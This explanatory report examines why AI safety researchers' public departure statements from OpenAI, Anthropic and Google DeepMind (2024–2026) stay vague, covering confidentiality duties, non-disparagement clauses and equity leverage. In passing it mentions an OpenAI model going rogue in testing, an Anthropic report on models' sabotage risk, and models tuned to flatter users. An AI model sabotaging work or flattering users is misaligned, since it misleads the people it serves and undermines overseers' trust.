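# What departing AI safety researchers' public statements leave vague, and why

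## Who leaves, what they publish and what binds them

Since 2024, many safety researchers leaving the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published departure statements, which are public posts, letters or essays about leaving. In many of these, the writer expresses grave concern about the company or the whole industry, praises the people still working there, and names no incident, decision or responsible person.

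Readers have proposed several reasons why the statements lack detail. A contract may forbid criticism, or the writer's shares may depend on the company's goodwill. The writer may have to keep company information confidential, or may want to keep friends and future employers. The statement may also leave nothing out, because the writer's objection was general from the start.

### What safety researchers do

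AI safety researchers do quite different kinds of work. Some of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's "AGI safety" staff as developing techniques to keep a future AGI from posing a catastrophic danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks. OpenAI's best-known group doing this work was the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

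Other safety staff work on models that are about to go on sale. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and was responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Future Humanism, a minor website. Sharma also wrote an early "safety case", which Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) defines as an explanation of why a system will be aligned and will not cause catastrophic harm. Turner adds that any credible safety case from Google DeepMind would rely heavily on trained people reading the model's "chain of thought", the rough account a model writes of what it is doing and why.

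AI companies publish safety reports, but their own staff write them and the companies decide what goes in. An outsider who wants to know whether a launch went ahead over the safety team's objections has few sources besides the people who leave. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* jokingly uses the term "OpenAI Kremlinologist", and the comparison is fair because Kremlinologists guessed at Soviet policy from who had lost which post.

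How much such guesses are worth depends on what else is known. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, almost immediately after Sutskever and Leike left, and a commentary in Lawfare concluded that the company probably no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That inference had support beyond the two resignations, because OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team, yet Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Resignations alone are much weaker evidence, since turnover at big technology firms is not unusual, as Tech Brew (2026) pointed out in an overview of the February 2026 exits. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic and Lilian Weng left for a start-up, and both departures are equally consistent with a safety objection and an ordinary career move.

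Job titles also need care because they bear on how much a person could have seen. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* introduced Sharma as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. That description is compatible with Anthropic's statement to CNN (2026) that Sharma was not its head of safety and did not run its broader safeguards.

Some people who leave with a public warning did not work on safety, or objected to something other than safety. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on how to train models. Turner objected to a military contract, and so did Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer whose resignation Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. These cases are useful for comparison because the writers worked for similar employers under similar contracts.

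### Four forms of departure statement

The shortest form is a post on X, or a thread of several. Leike used a thread in May 2024 to say that safety had lost out to products, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. A thread has room for a complaint and perhaps an example or two, and each post has to make sense to people who see it alone, which favours general sentences. But X now allows essay-length posts, so limited space explains less of the vagueness than it once did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, calls Coxon's post "lengthy", yet the charges Nolan quotes are still about OpenAI and Anthropic as whole companies.

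Sharma wrote a letter to colleagues and then posted it on X on 9 February 2026. Colleagues already know the projects, the arguments and who was involved, so a letter to them can allude to things that public readers would need explained. CNN found only vague references to Anthropic in Sharma's letter. Some of that vagueness may come from writing for colleagues, although a writer can add explanations before publishing.

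Turner's essay about leaving Google DeepMind had no space limit and is full of names and dates, but Turner still chose to leave some details out. The essay describes messages to executives, a petition with about 250 signatures and a 25-page proposal for contract terms. It quotes nobody's private words without permission, a rule that Turner says "cut content which would have supported my arguments". It also doesn't include the full petition, because Turner had told the signatories that it was not public.

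Turner also published a shorter version in the news outlet Transformer, so the two can be compared to see the effect of length alone. The long essay describes a conference organisation's failure to hold a promised poll of its members, including several days of texts and changing explanations from its interim director. The shorter version, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, gives the outcome in one sentence and omits the director and the petition. It keeps the accusations against the best-known people, but most of what it cuts is material a reader would need to check them.

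A newspaper or magazine article also has a word limit, as well as an editor and readers who may never have heard of the author's team. Robinson resigned in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, praising "my former colleagues" as smart and hard-working but saying that the company was rushing between launches and not taking enough care. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson did cite an incident, OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. That incident was already public, and a writer can cite a known event without revealing anything new to a general reader, who will recognise it.

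### From hiring to departure

The contracts are easier to follow through the career of one invented safety researcher, Ines. Her terms are a simplified version of common ones.

A hypothetical researcher joins an AI company on 1 January 2024 and signs a confidentiality agreement that day. The agreement obliges her not to reveal non-public company information, whether it is flattering or harmful to the company. This confidentiality duty begins before she has learned anything worth hiding and covers what she learns later, such as test results, launch plans or the abilities of unreleased models. People can lose their jobs over it. In early October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) identified them as alignment and safety researchers in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*. OpenAI did not say publicly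 what the information was. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, objected that knowing the type of information was crucial to judging whether such a drastic step was justified.

Ines's pay includes equity, meaning a stake in the company. She gets a promise of 4,800 shares spread over four years. For the first year she owns none of them. On her first anniversary 1,200 become hers at once, and after that another 100 each month. The shares she has already earned are vested equity. The rest are unvested equity: promised shares that she loses if she leaves before the set dates. (Some companies grant share-like units instead, and the same two words apply.)

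Ines's company is not publicly traded, so to turn her vested shares into cash she has to wait for a tender offer, an organised chance to sell them. If the company decides who may take part, she has a reason to stay on good terms with it even after all her shares have vested. A public listing would weaken that reason, and Nolan reported in September 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for one.

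Ines resigns at the end of June 2026, after 30 months. She keeps her 3,000 vested shares and loses the 1,800 that had not vested. The company sends her an exit agreement, which usually offers a departing employee money or rights in return for promises. Its main part is a general release, in which Ines would give up her legal claims against the company. It may also include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret.

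The exit agreement doesn't bind Ines until she signs it, though she has already owed the company confidentiality for two and a half years. If she refuses to sign, she loses whatever the company was offering in exchange, which might be some months of severance pay or far more. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that former OpenAI staff who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity.

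After Ines leaves, her confidentiality duty continues, often with no end date. If she signed a non-disparagement clause, that still applies too. She also still holds her 3,000 shares and knows everyone she worked with. If she did not sign the clause, she may publish a freedom-to-speak declaration, which is a former employee's public statement that no non-disparagement clause binds them. Readers then know that such a clause doesn't explain what she leaves out, but they can't tell whether confidentiality does.

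The law makes some exceptions to these promises. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation if it concerns the right subject and goes to the right recipient. Ines might be protected if she describes a danger to a regulator but not if she posts the same words on X. People disagree about whether the existing exceptions are broad enough for AI. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* covers a June 2024 letter in which AI company staff called for a way for employees to act when a leading AI company endangers safety.

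People often run the two main restrictions together under the name "NDA", and most of the confusion about departure statements starts there. Suppose Ines wants to publish two sentences:

- "The leadership is reckless."
- "In March the unreleased model completed 41 of 50 hacking tasks."

If Ines says "The leadership is reckless", she may breach a non-disparagement clause even though she reveals no secret. Publishing the test result may breach her confidentiality duty, although it criticises nobody. If she refused the exit agreement, she can publish the remark about the leadership but must still keep the score to herself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, was in that position. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that spring's resignations, he gave up equity to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement and remained under a duty of confidentiality.

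A sentence that combines them, such as "The leadership released the model although it had completed 41 of 50 hacking tasks," may breach both promises. It is also the most useful sentence to an outsider, because it includes an incident, a decision and the people responsible.

### Main departures, 2024 to 2026

Accounts sometimes differ by a day. Nolan dates Coxon's post to a Monday, while the Associated Press text in Fortune (2026) has Tuesday.

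- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, who had left by the 18th.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, OpenAI, the other co-head, days later.
- August 2024: John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and alignment lead, whose move to Anthropic appears in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.
- 23 October 2024: Miles Brundage, OpenAI, whose team advised on policy for advanced AI, as Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported.
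- November 2024: Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead.
- Late 2025: Andrea Vallone, OpenAI, who led safety research on mental health; the approximate date is from Gizmodo.
- 9 February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, who led the Safeguards Research team.
- February 2026: Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI researcher, in the same week as Sharma.
- 9 June 2026: Alex Turner, Google DeepMind research scientist (comparison case: military work).
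- July 2026: Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, who left as the company merged safety with research, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.
- July 2026: Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist and former leader of its Mission Alignment team.
- 7 or 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, Anthropic (comparison case: worked on training models).
- Early October 2026: three OpenAI alignment and safety researchers (comparison case: dismissals).
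- 3 October 2026: David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team.
- October 2026: Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind research engineer (comparison case: military work).

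## What the statements leave out

### Five things a writer can do

Readers use "vague" to describe several different things, and a contract may explain one of them but not another. The sentence that Ines could not safely publish illustrates the differences: "The leadership released the model although it had completed 41 of 50 hacking tasks."

A departing researcher who knows that her company ran a hacking test can leave it out of her post. If she only gives her last day and thanks her team, nobody outside the company learns about the test. William Saunders, who left OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024, announced his departure on a forum with a few lines about his work. When a reader asked why he had resigned, he answered "No comment." Most omissions are harder to spot because nobody asks about them.

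A departing researcher who can speak only in general terms might say, "The company releases its models too early." This is a serious charge, but nobody can check it against a particular release because it covers all of them. Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" is similarly general, as is the January 2025 warning by Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, that AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity. Adler did not immediately reply when Fortune (2025) asked him for more details. He may have had none to give, since someone can object to a race between companies without pointing to an incident at one of them.

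A departing researcher can allude to something without naming it, as in "After what happened in March, I can't stay." Readers then know that something specific has been left out, but almost nothing else about it. Sharma's phrase about "pressures to set aside what matters most" is probably the best-known example, although its wording could also be read as a general remark.

A departing researcher can hedge by writing, for example, "The leadership may have released the model too early." A hedge lowers the writer's stated confidence, often because she is unsure, but it doesn't have to make the claim less specific. Zoë Hitzig wrote that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be under way", then specified the principle she meant, a rule against maximising engagement just to sell more advertising.

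Or Ines can balance her criticism with praise. She could publish her whole sentence and add that the leaders are the most thoughtful people she has ever worked with, and readers would still have every fact. Leike praised OpenAI's "exceptionally smart, kind, and effective talent" shortly before criticising the company, and the praise didn't make his criticism less clear. Praise causes problems when a writer uses it in place of a criticism, or praises the same quality that the criticism questions.

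### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma's letter contains all five. In the week after leaving Anthropic, Sharma reposted it on Substack under the name mrinank, with a short preface, in a post titled *Why I Left Anthropic*.

Sharma is specific mostly about himself. He came to San Francisco two years earlier after finishing a PhD, and his last day was 9 February. Besides the work on sycophancy, bioterrorism and the safety case, he lists "internal transparency mechanisms" and a final project on how AI assistants could "distort our humanity". Outsiders can look some of this up. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) describes a study that Sharma co-authored and that came out a week before he resigned. The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and is probably connected to the final project. Among other things, it found users letting Claude write sensitive personal messages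 for them and then apparently sending them word for word.

He is just as clear about his plans. He hopes to take a poetry degree and wants to do more facilitation, coaching and community building.

Sharma's criticism takes up two sentences. He writes that he has often seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and in society at large.

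Sharma doesn't say which value he means. Safety is the obvious guess for a safety researcher, but honesty or openness inside the company would fit equally well. He mentions no decision in which a value lost out. The pressure might have come from investors, competitors, managers or the staff's own ambition, and "we" includes Sharma among the people feeling it. He also doesn't say whether anyone gave in. Both sentences would still be true if Anthropic had been under constant pressure to cut corners and had refused every time, so, read strictly, Sharma never accuses the company of doing anything wrong.

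The praise makes this harder to settle. Near the top of the letter he thanks colleagues for "a willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good", which is very close to the quality he doubts two paragraphs later. Both can be true of the same company, but the letter gives no example of how Anthropic behaved in a hard case.

The letter's most famous sentence, "The world is in peril", is about many connected crises, not Anthropic. Sharma writes that the danger comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons", and a footnote cites a book about the "meta-crisis" said to underlie these crises.

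A second footnote, which Sharma attaches to the words "what matters most", is much more relevant to the missing detail. He says he wrote about this at greater length in two internal documents. The first is titled *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the second is about using openness and accountability inside the company to strengthen its safety mission. He adds that he would like to share them, but "I am bound by internal confidentiality agreements."

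The footnote shows that Sharma's remark about pressures refers to something more detailed that he had already written down, and he tells readers that a confidentiality duty prevents him from sharing it. The titles also narrow the subject a little. The second matches the "internal transparency mechanisms" he says he is especially proud of, so part of his worry may have been whether Anthropic's own staff could see how well the company kept to its safety mission and hold leaders to account for it. But a document with such a title could as easily be a list of proposals as a record of failures, so the footnote is only weak evidence that the detail he left out was damaging.

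In another footnote, he identifies three former colleagues to whom he read a Mary Oliver poem at a team retreat in August 2024. They are the only Anthropic staff he identifies, and the reading and his last day are the only events at the company that he dates.

In the preface he writes that there is "a lot I want to share", and then announces a period of silence.

### How the press read it

Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* said Sharma's letter expressed deep concern for "something" and called it "extreme vagueposting". Landymore found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, but still saw hints of internal tension over safety. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* suggested that Sharma should have had ChatGPT write the letter.

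All three had evidently looked at the footnotes, because all three drew attention to the book on the meta-crisis, whose authors promote a philosophy called "CosmoErotic Humanism". PC Gamer counted four footnotes. None of the three reported the one about confidentiality agreements. Hawley's article presents its reprint as the full letter but omits the footnotes, so anyone who read the letter only there could not have known that Sharma had explained part of the vagueness himself.

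Without that footnote, people supplied their own meanings for the "pressures", producing four different complaints about Anthropic that Sharma had not made. PC Gamer took Sharma to be implying that Anthropic was departing from its principles to compete. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reported online speculation that Anthropic had compromised safety by shipping too fast; the company had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, only days before. The Decoder compared the exit to those of OpenAI researchers who had left over the pursuit of revenue. heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* connected the remark about values to criminals' misuse of Claude.

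Some reports also strengthened the charge when paraphrasing it. NDTV wrote that constant pressure "meant setting aside what mattered the most", but Sharma describes only the temptation to do so. The Decoder's headline said Sharma was warning of declining values at the company, but he describes a difficulty he saw "throughout my time here" and never says it got worse.

The commercial reading gained some support afterwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported on 17 February that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had admitted in a podcast interview that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. Sharma may well have felt that pressure, but Amodei's remark doesn't show what the two documents were about.

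South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) traced one misreading in detail. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by its AI models at about the time Sharma resigned, and readers concluded that the safety lead had left because of what was in the report. South First wrote of the resignation letter, "It does not accuse. It laments," which is closer to Sharma's text than most of the coverage.

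Landymore suggested, more cynically, that many such resignations are advertisements for the person leaving or for a start-up they are about to join, since a few loaded hints will usually produce headlines. Landymore conceded that this explanation fits Sharma badly, because Sharma's plan was a poetry degree rather than a start-up.

### OpenAI in the spring of 2024

People had been guessing at missing details for years before Sharma's letter. In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost faith in him but giving little explanation. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever apologised. "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase, according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, and many who repeated it imagined a frightening discovery in the laboratory. When safety researchers left in the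 following months, their audience already expected them to have a secret.

Daniel Kokotajlo first explained his departure publicly in one line on his profile page at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes him as saying he quit in April 2024 after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". His objection is general, but clearer than the one in Sharma's letter. He says that he distrusts how the company would act when AGI is near, but he doesn't say what changed his mind.

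Kokotajlo may not have left over any single event. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running log of that May's events, includes a fuller comment he gave to the news site Vox, saying that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He had joined hoping that the company would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer, and it "slowly became clear to many of us" that it would not. His loss of trust built up over two years, which makes it hard to tie to a particular date. He had also not yet decided how much to say. In a forum discussion about the equity he had given up, he explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI later, wasn't sure yet what he would say, and was a bit scared of media attention.

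Sutskever's statement of 14 May 2024 contained no criticism. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He endorsed Altman, two other leaders and his own successor, and said he was leaving for a project that meant a great deal to him personally. Hetzner understandably concluded that Sutskever did not seem to be leaving over safety.

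Two years later Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that he had spent about a year before the November 2023 board vote gathering proof for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". The resulting document was 52 pages long, and he confirmed that the conduct in question included setting executives against one another. He had put this case together only months before endorsing Altman in one of the warmest farewells in this history.

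The farewell may still have been sincere. Fortune (2026) also reports that Sutskever came to regret his part in the removal, and that he signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. By May 2024 he may have come to think better of Altman, or decided that the dispute was over. The testimony also concerned a chief executive's honesty and described nothing like the laboratory discovery that people had imagined. But it does show that someone can know many details and still write a warm statement that includes none of them.

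Jan Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, and his first post about it was "I resigned." The log of that week lists his reasons at that stage as unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". Goldman and Kahn reported that Leike published a much more informative thread three days later, so judging his departure by the first post alone would have been premature.

The thread is specific in places. He says his team had been "struggling for compute" (the processing power needed to run experiments) in recent months, and that this was making crucial research harder. He lists areas that deserved more of the company's effort, including security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact. He also says he wants OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company".

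Leike wrote that he had disagreed with "OpenAI leadership" about the company's core priorities "until we finally reached a breaking point", but he doesn't say who the leaders were or what the breaking point was. He doesn't name the "shiny products" either. Many readers probably thought of GPT-4o, a new model released that same week, but Leike was describing "past years" and can't have meant only that.

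Leike's remark about computing power carried more weight than its wording suggests. He didn't mention OpenAI's public pledge of 20 percent to his team, but readers could compare his remark with it, and journalists had a definite question to ask. TechCrunch soon reported, citing someone on the team, that OpenAI had often refused the team's requests for even part of that computing power. Leike gave no figures, but he named a resource, a team and a rough period, which was much more specific than Sharma's "pressures" and gave reporters enough to work with.

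Hints did not satisfy everyone. When current and former AI company staff published their open letter that June, the newsletter Platformer ran its analysis under the headline *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

### A resignation over advertising

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on Monday 9 February 2026, which was also Sharma's last day at Anthropic, according to the dates in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig had spent two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models and on its early safety policies, so safety was only part of the job. Hitzig's departure statement was an essay in The New York Times, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted.

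Hitzig states in the essay's first sentence that OpenAI had started testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week, and then explains exactly what is wrong with that decision. People have told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. Advertising based on these conversations could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet understands.

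Hitzig grants that advertising is not immoral in itself and that it helps pay for people who can't afford a subscription. OpenAI had promised to label the ads clearly, put them below the answers and keep them from influencing what the chatbot says. Hitzig expects OpenAI to keep those promises in the first version, but worries about later versions, once the company depends on the income.

Hitzig's essay cites Facebook as evidence. Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later dropped the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that changes it had advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig also cites reports that OpenAI already tunes its models to increase the number of daily users, "likely" by making them more flattering.

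Three alternatives to the company's plan follow. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge that funds cheap access for everyone else. If there must be advertising, a board that includes independent experts and user representatives could have binding power over how the company uses people's conversations. Alternatively, a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its members could control the data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA already does for health data.

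Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* compared that week's two resignations and found Hitzig's warning "real and imminent", unlike Sharma's "vague, unnamed crisis". The comparison is a bit unfair to Sharma. Everything specific in Hitzig's essay was already public. OpenAI had announced the ads, the Facebook history was on the record, and Hitzig relied on press reports for OpenAI's own conduct, despite two years inside the company. The essay describes no internal test results or meetings. If Sharma's complaint was about something that Anthropic had never announced, he could not have used public information to make it specific, as Hitzig did.

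Hitzig is also vague in writing that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". Readers have to work out from the rest of the essay which questions those were.

Hitzig named a specific decision, so OpenAI could respond to it. According to heise online, OpenAI told the BBC that it keeps conversations with ChatGPT confidential and never sells users' data to advertisers. This doesn't really answer Hitzig's concern, which was what OpenAI itself might do with the conversations. But readers could compare the objection with the reply and see the gap, which they couldn't do with a phrase as vague as "pressures to set aside what matters most".

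### The statements compared

In the table, "person" means someone the writer holds responsible, and "date" means when the problem arose, which is usually not when the writer left.

| Statement | Incident | Decision | Person | Date | Evidence | Remedy requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, profile line, spring 2024 | None | None | None; the company as a whole | None; concerns future conduct | None | None |
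| Sutskever, post, 14 May 2024 | None | None | None; praises four leaders by name | None | None | None |
| Leike, thread, 17 May 2024 | No single one; shortages of computing power | None; "core priorities" | "OpenAI leadership" | "Past few months" and "past years" | Own experience, without figures | More work on listed safety topics; a "safety-first" company |
| Sharma, letter, 9 February 2026 | None | None | None; "we" | "Throughout my time here" | Two internal documents, titles only | None |
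| Hitzig, essay, 11 February 2026 | None from inside OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | None; the company as a whole | That week | Facebook's history and press reports | Three alternatives |

The column for persons has the fewest entries. Even Hitzig, who is specific about nearly everything else, blames no individual. Leike comes closest when he refers to "OpenAI leadership", which at the time meant a few people any interested reader could have named. The only executives any of the five writers name are the ones Sutskever praises.

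The five statements in the table were chosen because they are famous, and most departures are not, so they can't show how common vagueness is among everyone who leaves. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Few of those who had left published anything that newspapers quoted. The impression of a pattern comes from a small group. PC Gamer quotes a joke on X that the AI safety resignation letter is now "a distinct literary genre". The person who made the joke lists five authors, including Sutskever, who gave no warning.

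The famous statements could make departing researchers seem vaguer or blunter than they usually are. Much of the coverage of Sharma's letter focused on how cryptic it was, so vagueness may help a statement become famous. A blunt prediction of disaster may also help, like the one in Jacob Coxon's September 2026 post about leaving Anthropic, which had drawn more than 115 million views when Axios interviewed him (*Scoop*, 2026). Short, polite notes rarely attract such attention. Two other researchers who left Anthropic in early 2026, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, said only that they were going to "start something new", according to Hawley, and that may have been the whole truth.

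Other people make specific criticisms in private but publish nothing. Landymore mentions Tom Cunningham, who is a comparison case because he was an economics researcher at OpenAI, not a safety researcher. Before leaving, Cunningham accused the company, in an internal message to colleagues, of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research on AI's harmful effects. His accusation was more specific than most of those in the table, but Landymore counts him among those who left quietly.

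## Clauses that forbid criticism

A non-disparagement clause would explain why someone criticises a company to colleagues but leaves without criticising it publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept such a clause, on terms so severe that readers had good reason to suspect a contract was the reason for any guarded departure statement.

### OpenAI's exit papers until May 2024

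The journalist Kelsey Piper described the papers in two reports for the news site Vox, on 17 and 22 May 2024. OpenAI paid its employees partly in share-like units. Anyone who left had to sign a general release within 60 days to keep even their vested units, and OpenAI repeated this condition in its letter to departing employees.

Many companies ask for a general release, which by itself doesn't restrict criticism, but the one OpenAI supplied contained other promises. A comment in the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* calls this "a trick", because employees who had agreed to sign a release then received one with additional terms. In principle they could have had a lawyer draft a plain release and signed that instead, but few people would think of that while leaving a job.

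The most important addition was a non-disparagement clause. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's report that the agreement forbade people to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives". Another term forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed, so even telling a reporter that they had signed something and couldn't talk would break it. According to the part of Piper's report that Willison reproduces, someone who signed and criticised OpenAI years later could lose all their vested equity, as could someone who refused to sign.

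Departing employees who agreed not to criticize the company also had to keep that agreement secret, so outsiders could not tell what their silence meant. When William Saunders answered "No comment" to a question about why he had resigned, he might have had nothing to add, wanted privacy, or been bound by such an agreement.

OpenAI gave departing employees little time to decide whether to sign. In two cases Piper examined, the papers expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another week, the company reminded them that not signing could affect their equity. Suppose Ines, the invented researcher, had left OpenAI in early 2024 with 3,000 vested units. She would have had a week to find a lawyer, learn whether OpenAI could really cancel the units, and decide whether to give up criticising the company for life. The equity documents allowed her 60 days, but that would have been little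 help once the company had told her its offer expired after seven.

One employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning that it might cancel his units and warned instead that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. He would still own the units but might be unable to sell them. The new threat was probably easier to defend legally, since a company has more freedom to choose whom it invites to a sale than to reclaim pay someone has earned.

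Exit agreements with non-disparagement clauses are common in many industries, usually in return for severance pay. OpenAI's agreements differed because people had to sign to protect equity they had already vested. The opening of Piper's second report, reprinted in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), calls this threat to vested equity "fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley" and puts the sums at stake in the millions of dollars. Most people signed, and Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known exception.

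### The apology and the memo

Sam Altman replied on X the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

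Altman may well be right that nobody lost equity, but that is a weak defence, because OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat once people had signed because of it.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept, because Piper's second report showed which executives had signed which documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president for personnel, had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement with the lifelong ban. In April 2023, Altman himself had signed the founding documents of the holding company that managed the units, which gave OpenAI broad power to cancel units or block their sale.

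Chief executives sign many long documents, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew what his staff were telling departing employees a year later. But the power to cancel employees' earned pay was a major provision, and three senior colleagues had signed papers that relied on it. Kwon told Vox that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had gone on.

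Altman first tried to fix this by inviting worried former employees to contact him. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* reasonably doubts that this was the best way. A former employee would have had to approach the chief executive, admit to wanting to criticise his company, and trust him to respond well. Some forum readers also suspected that a private renegotiation would end with another secret agreement.

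Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI sent its former employees a memo, which CNBC saw. The company promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the non-solicitation clauses, which restrict attempts to recruit former colleagues. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers.

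The spokesperson made one exception, for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI did not say how many people had such clauses. They are usually negotiated, so senior people and those who left after a dispute are the most likely to have them. Some of these people may have had the most to tell.

The memo's promise not to cancel units also left open whether critics could sell them. OpenAI had threatened to block sales after an employee got legal advice. A change to the standard papers also doesn't rule out a clause against criticism in an individual settlement. The memo did not change the confidentiality duty that employees had accepted when they joined.

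### Anthropic's severance agreements

About a month later, at the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar accusation there against Anthropic. He wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a large financial incentive to promise never to criticise it and never to tell anyone about the promise. Habryka said he was confident of this from private information that he couldn't share. He also said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do.

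Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum within days. He said that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had come to think that the terms conflicted with its mission, he said, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

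Anthropic confirmed most of the accusation, and its account differs from Habryka's mainly about secrecy. Habryka described a promise to tell nobody about the agreement, while McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. On either account, some former employees had reason to think they couldn't explain their silence.

McCandlish's promise not to enforce the old clauses covered only safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise how Anthropic treated its staff would have had to ask whether the promise applied. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy made a firmer commitment about later agreements. Any non-disparagement clause in them would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

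### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's own clause forbidding criticism became public in autumn 2026 through Sofia Liguori, one of the comparison cases. She joined the company in May 2023 to work on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She now calls that job "building the nice face of the devil", as Breese reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026).

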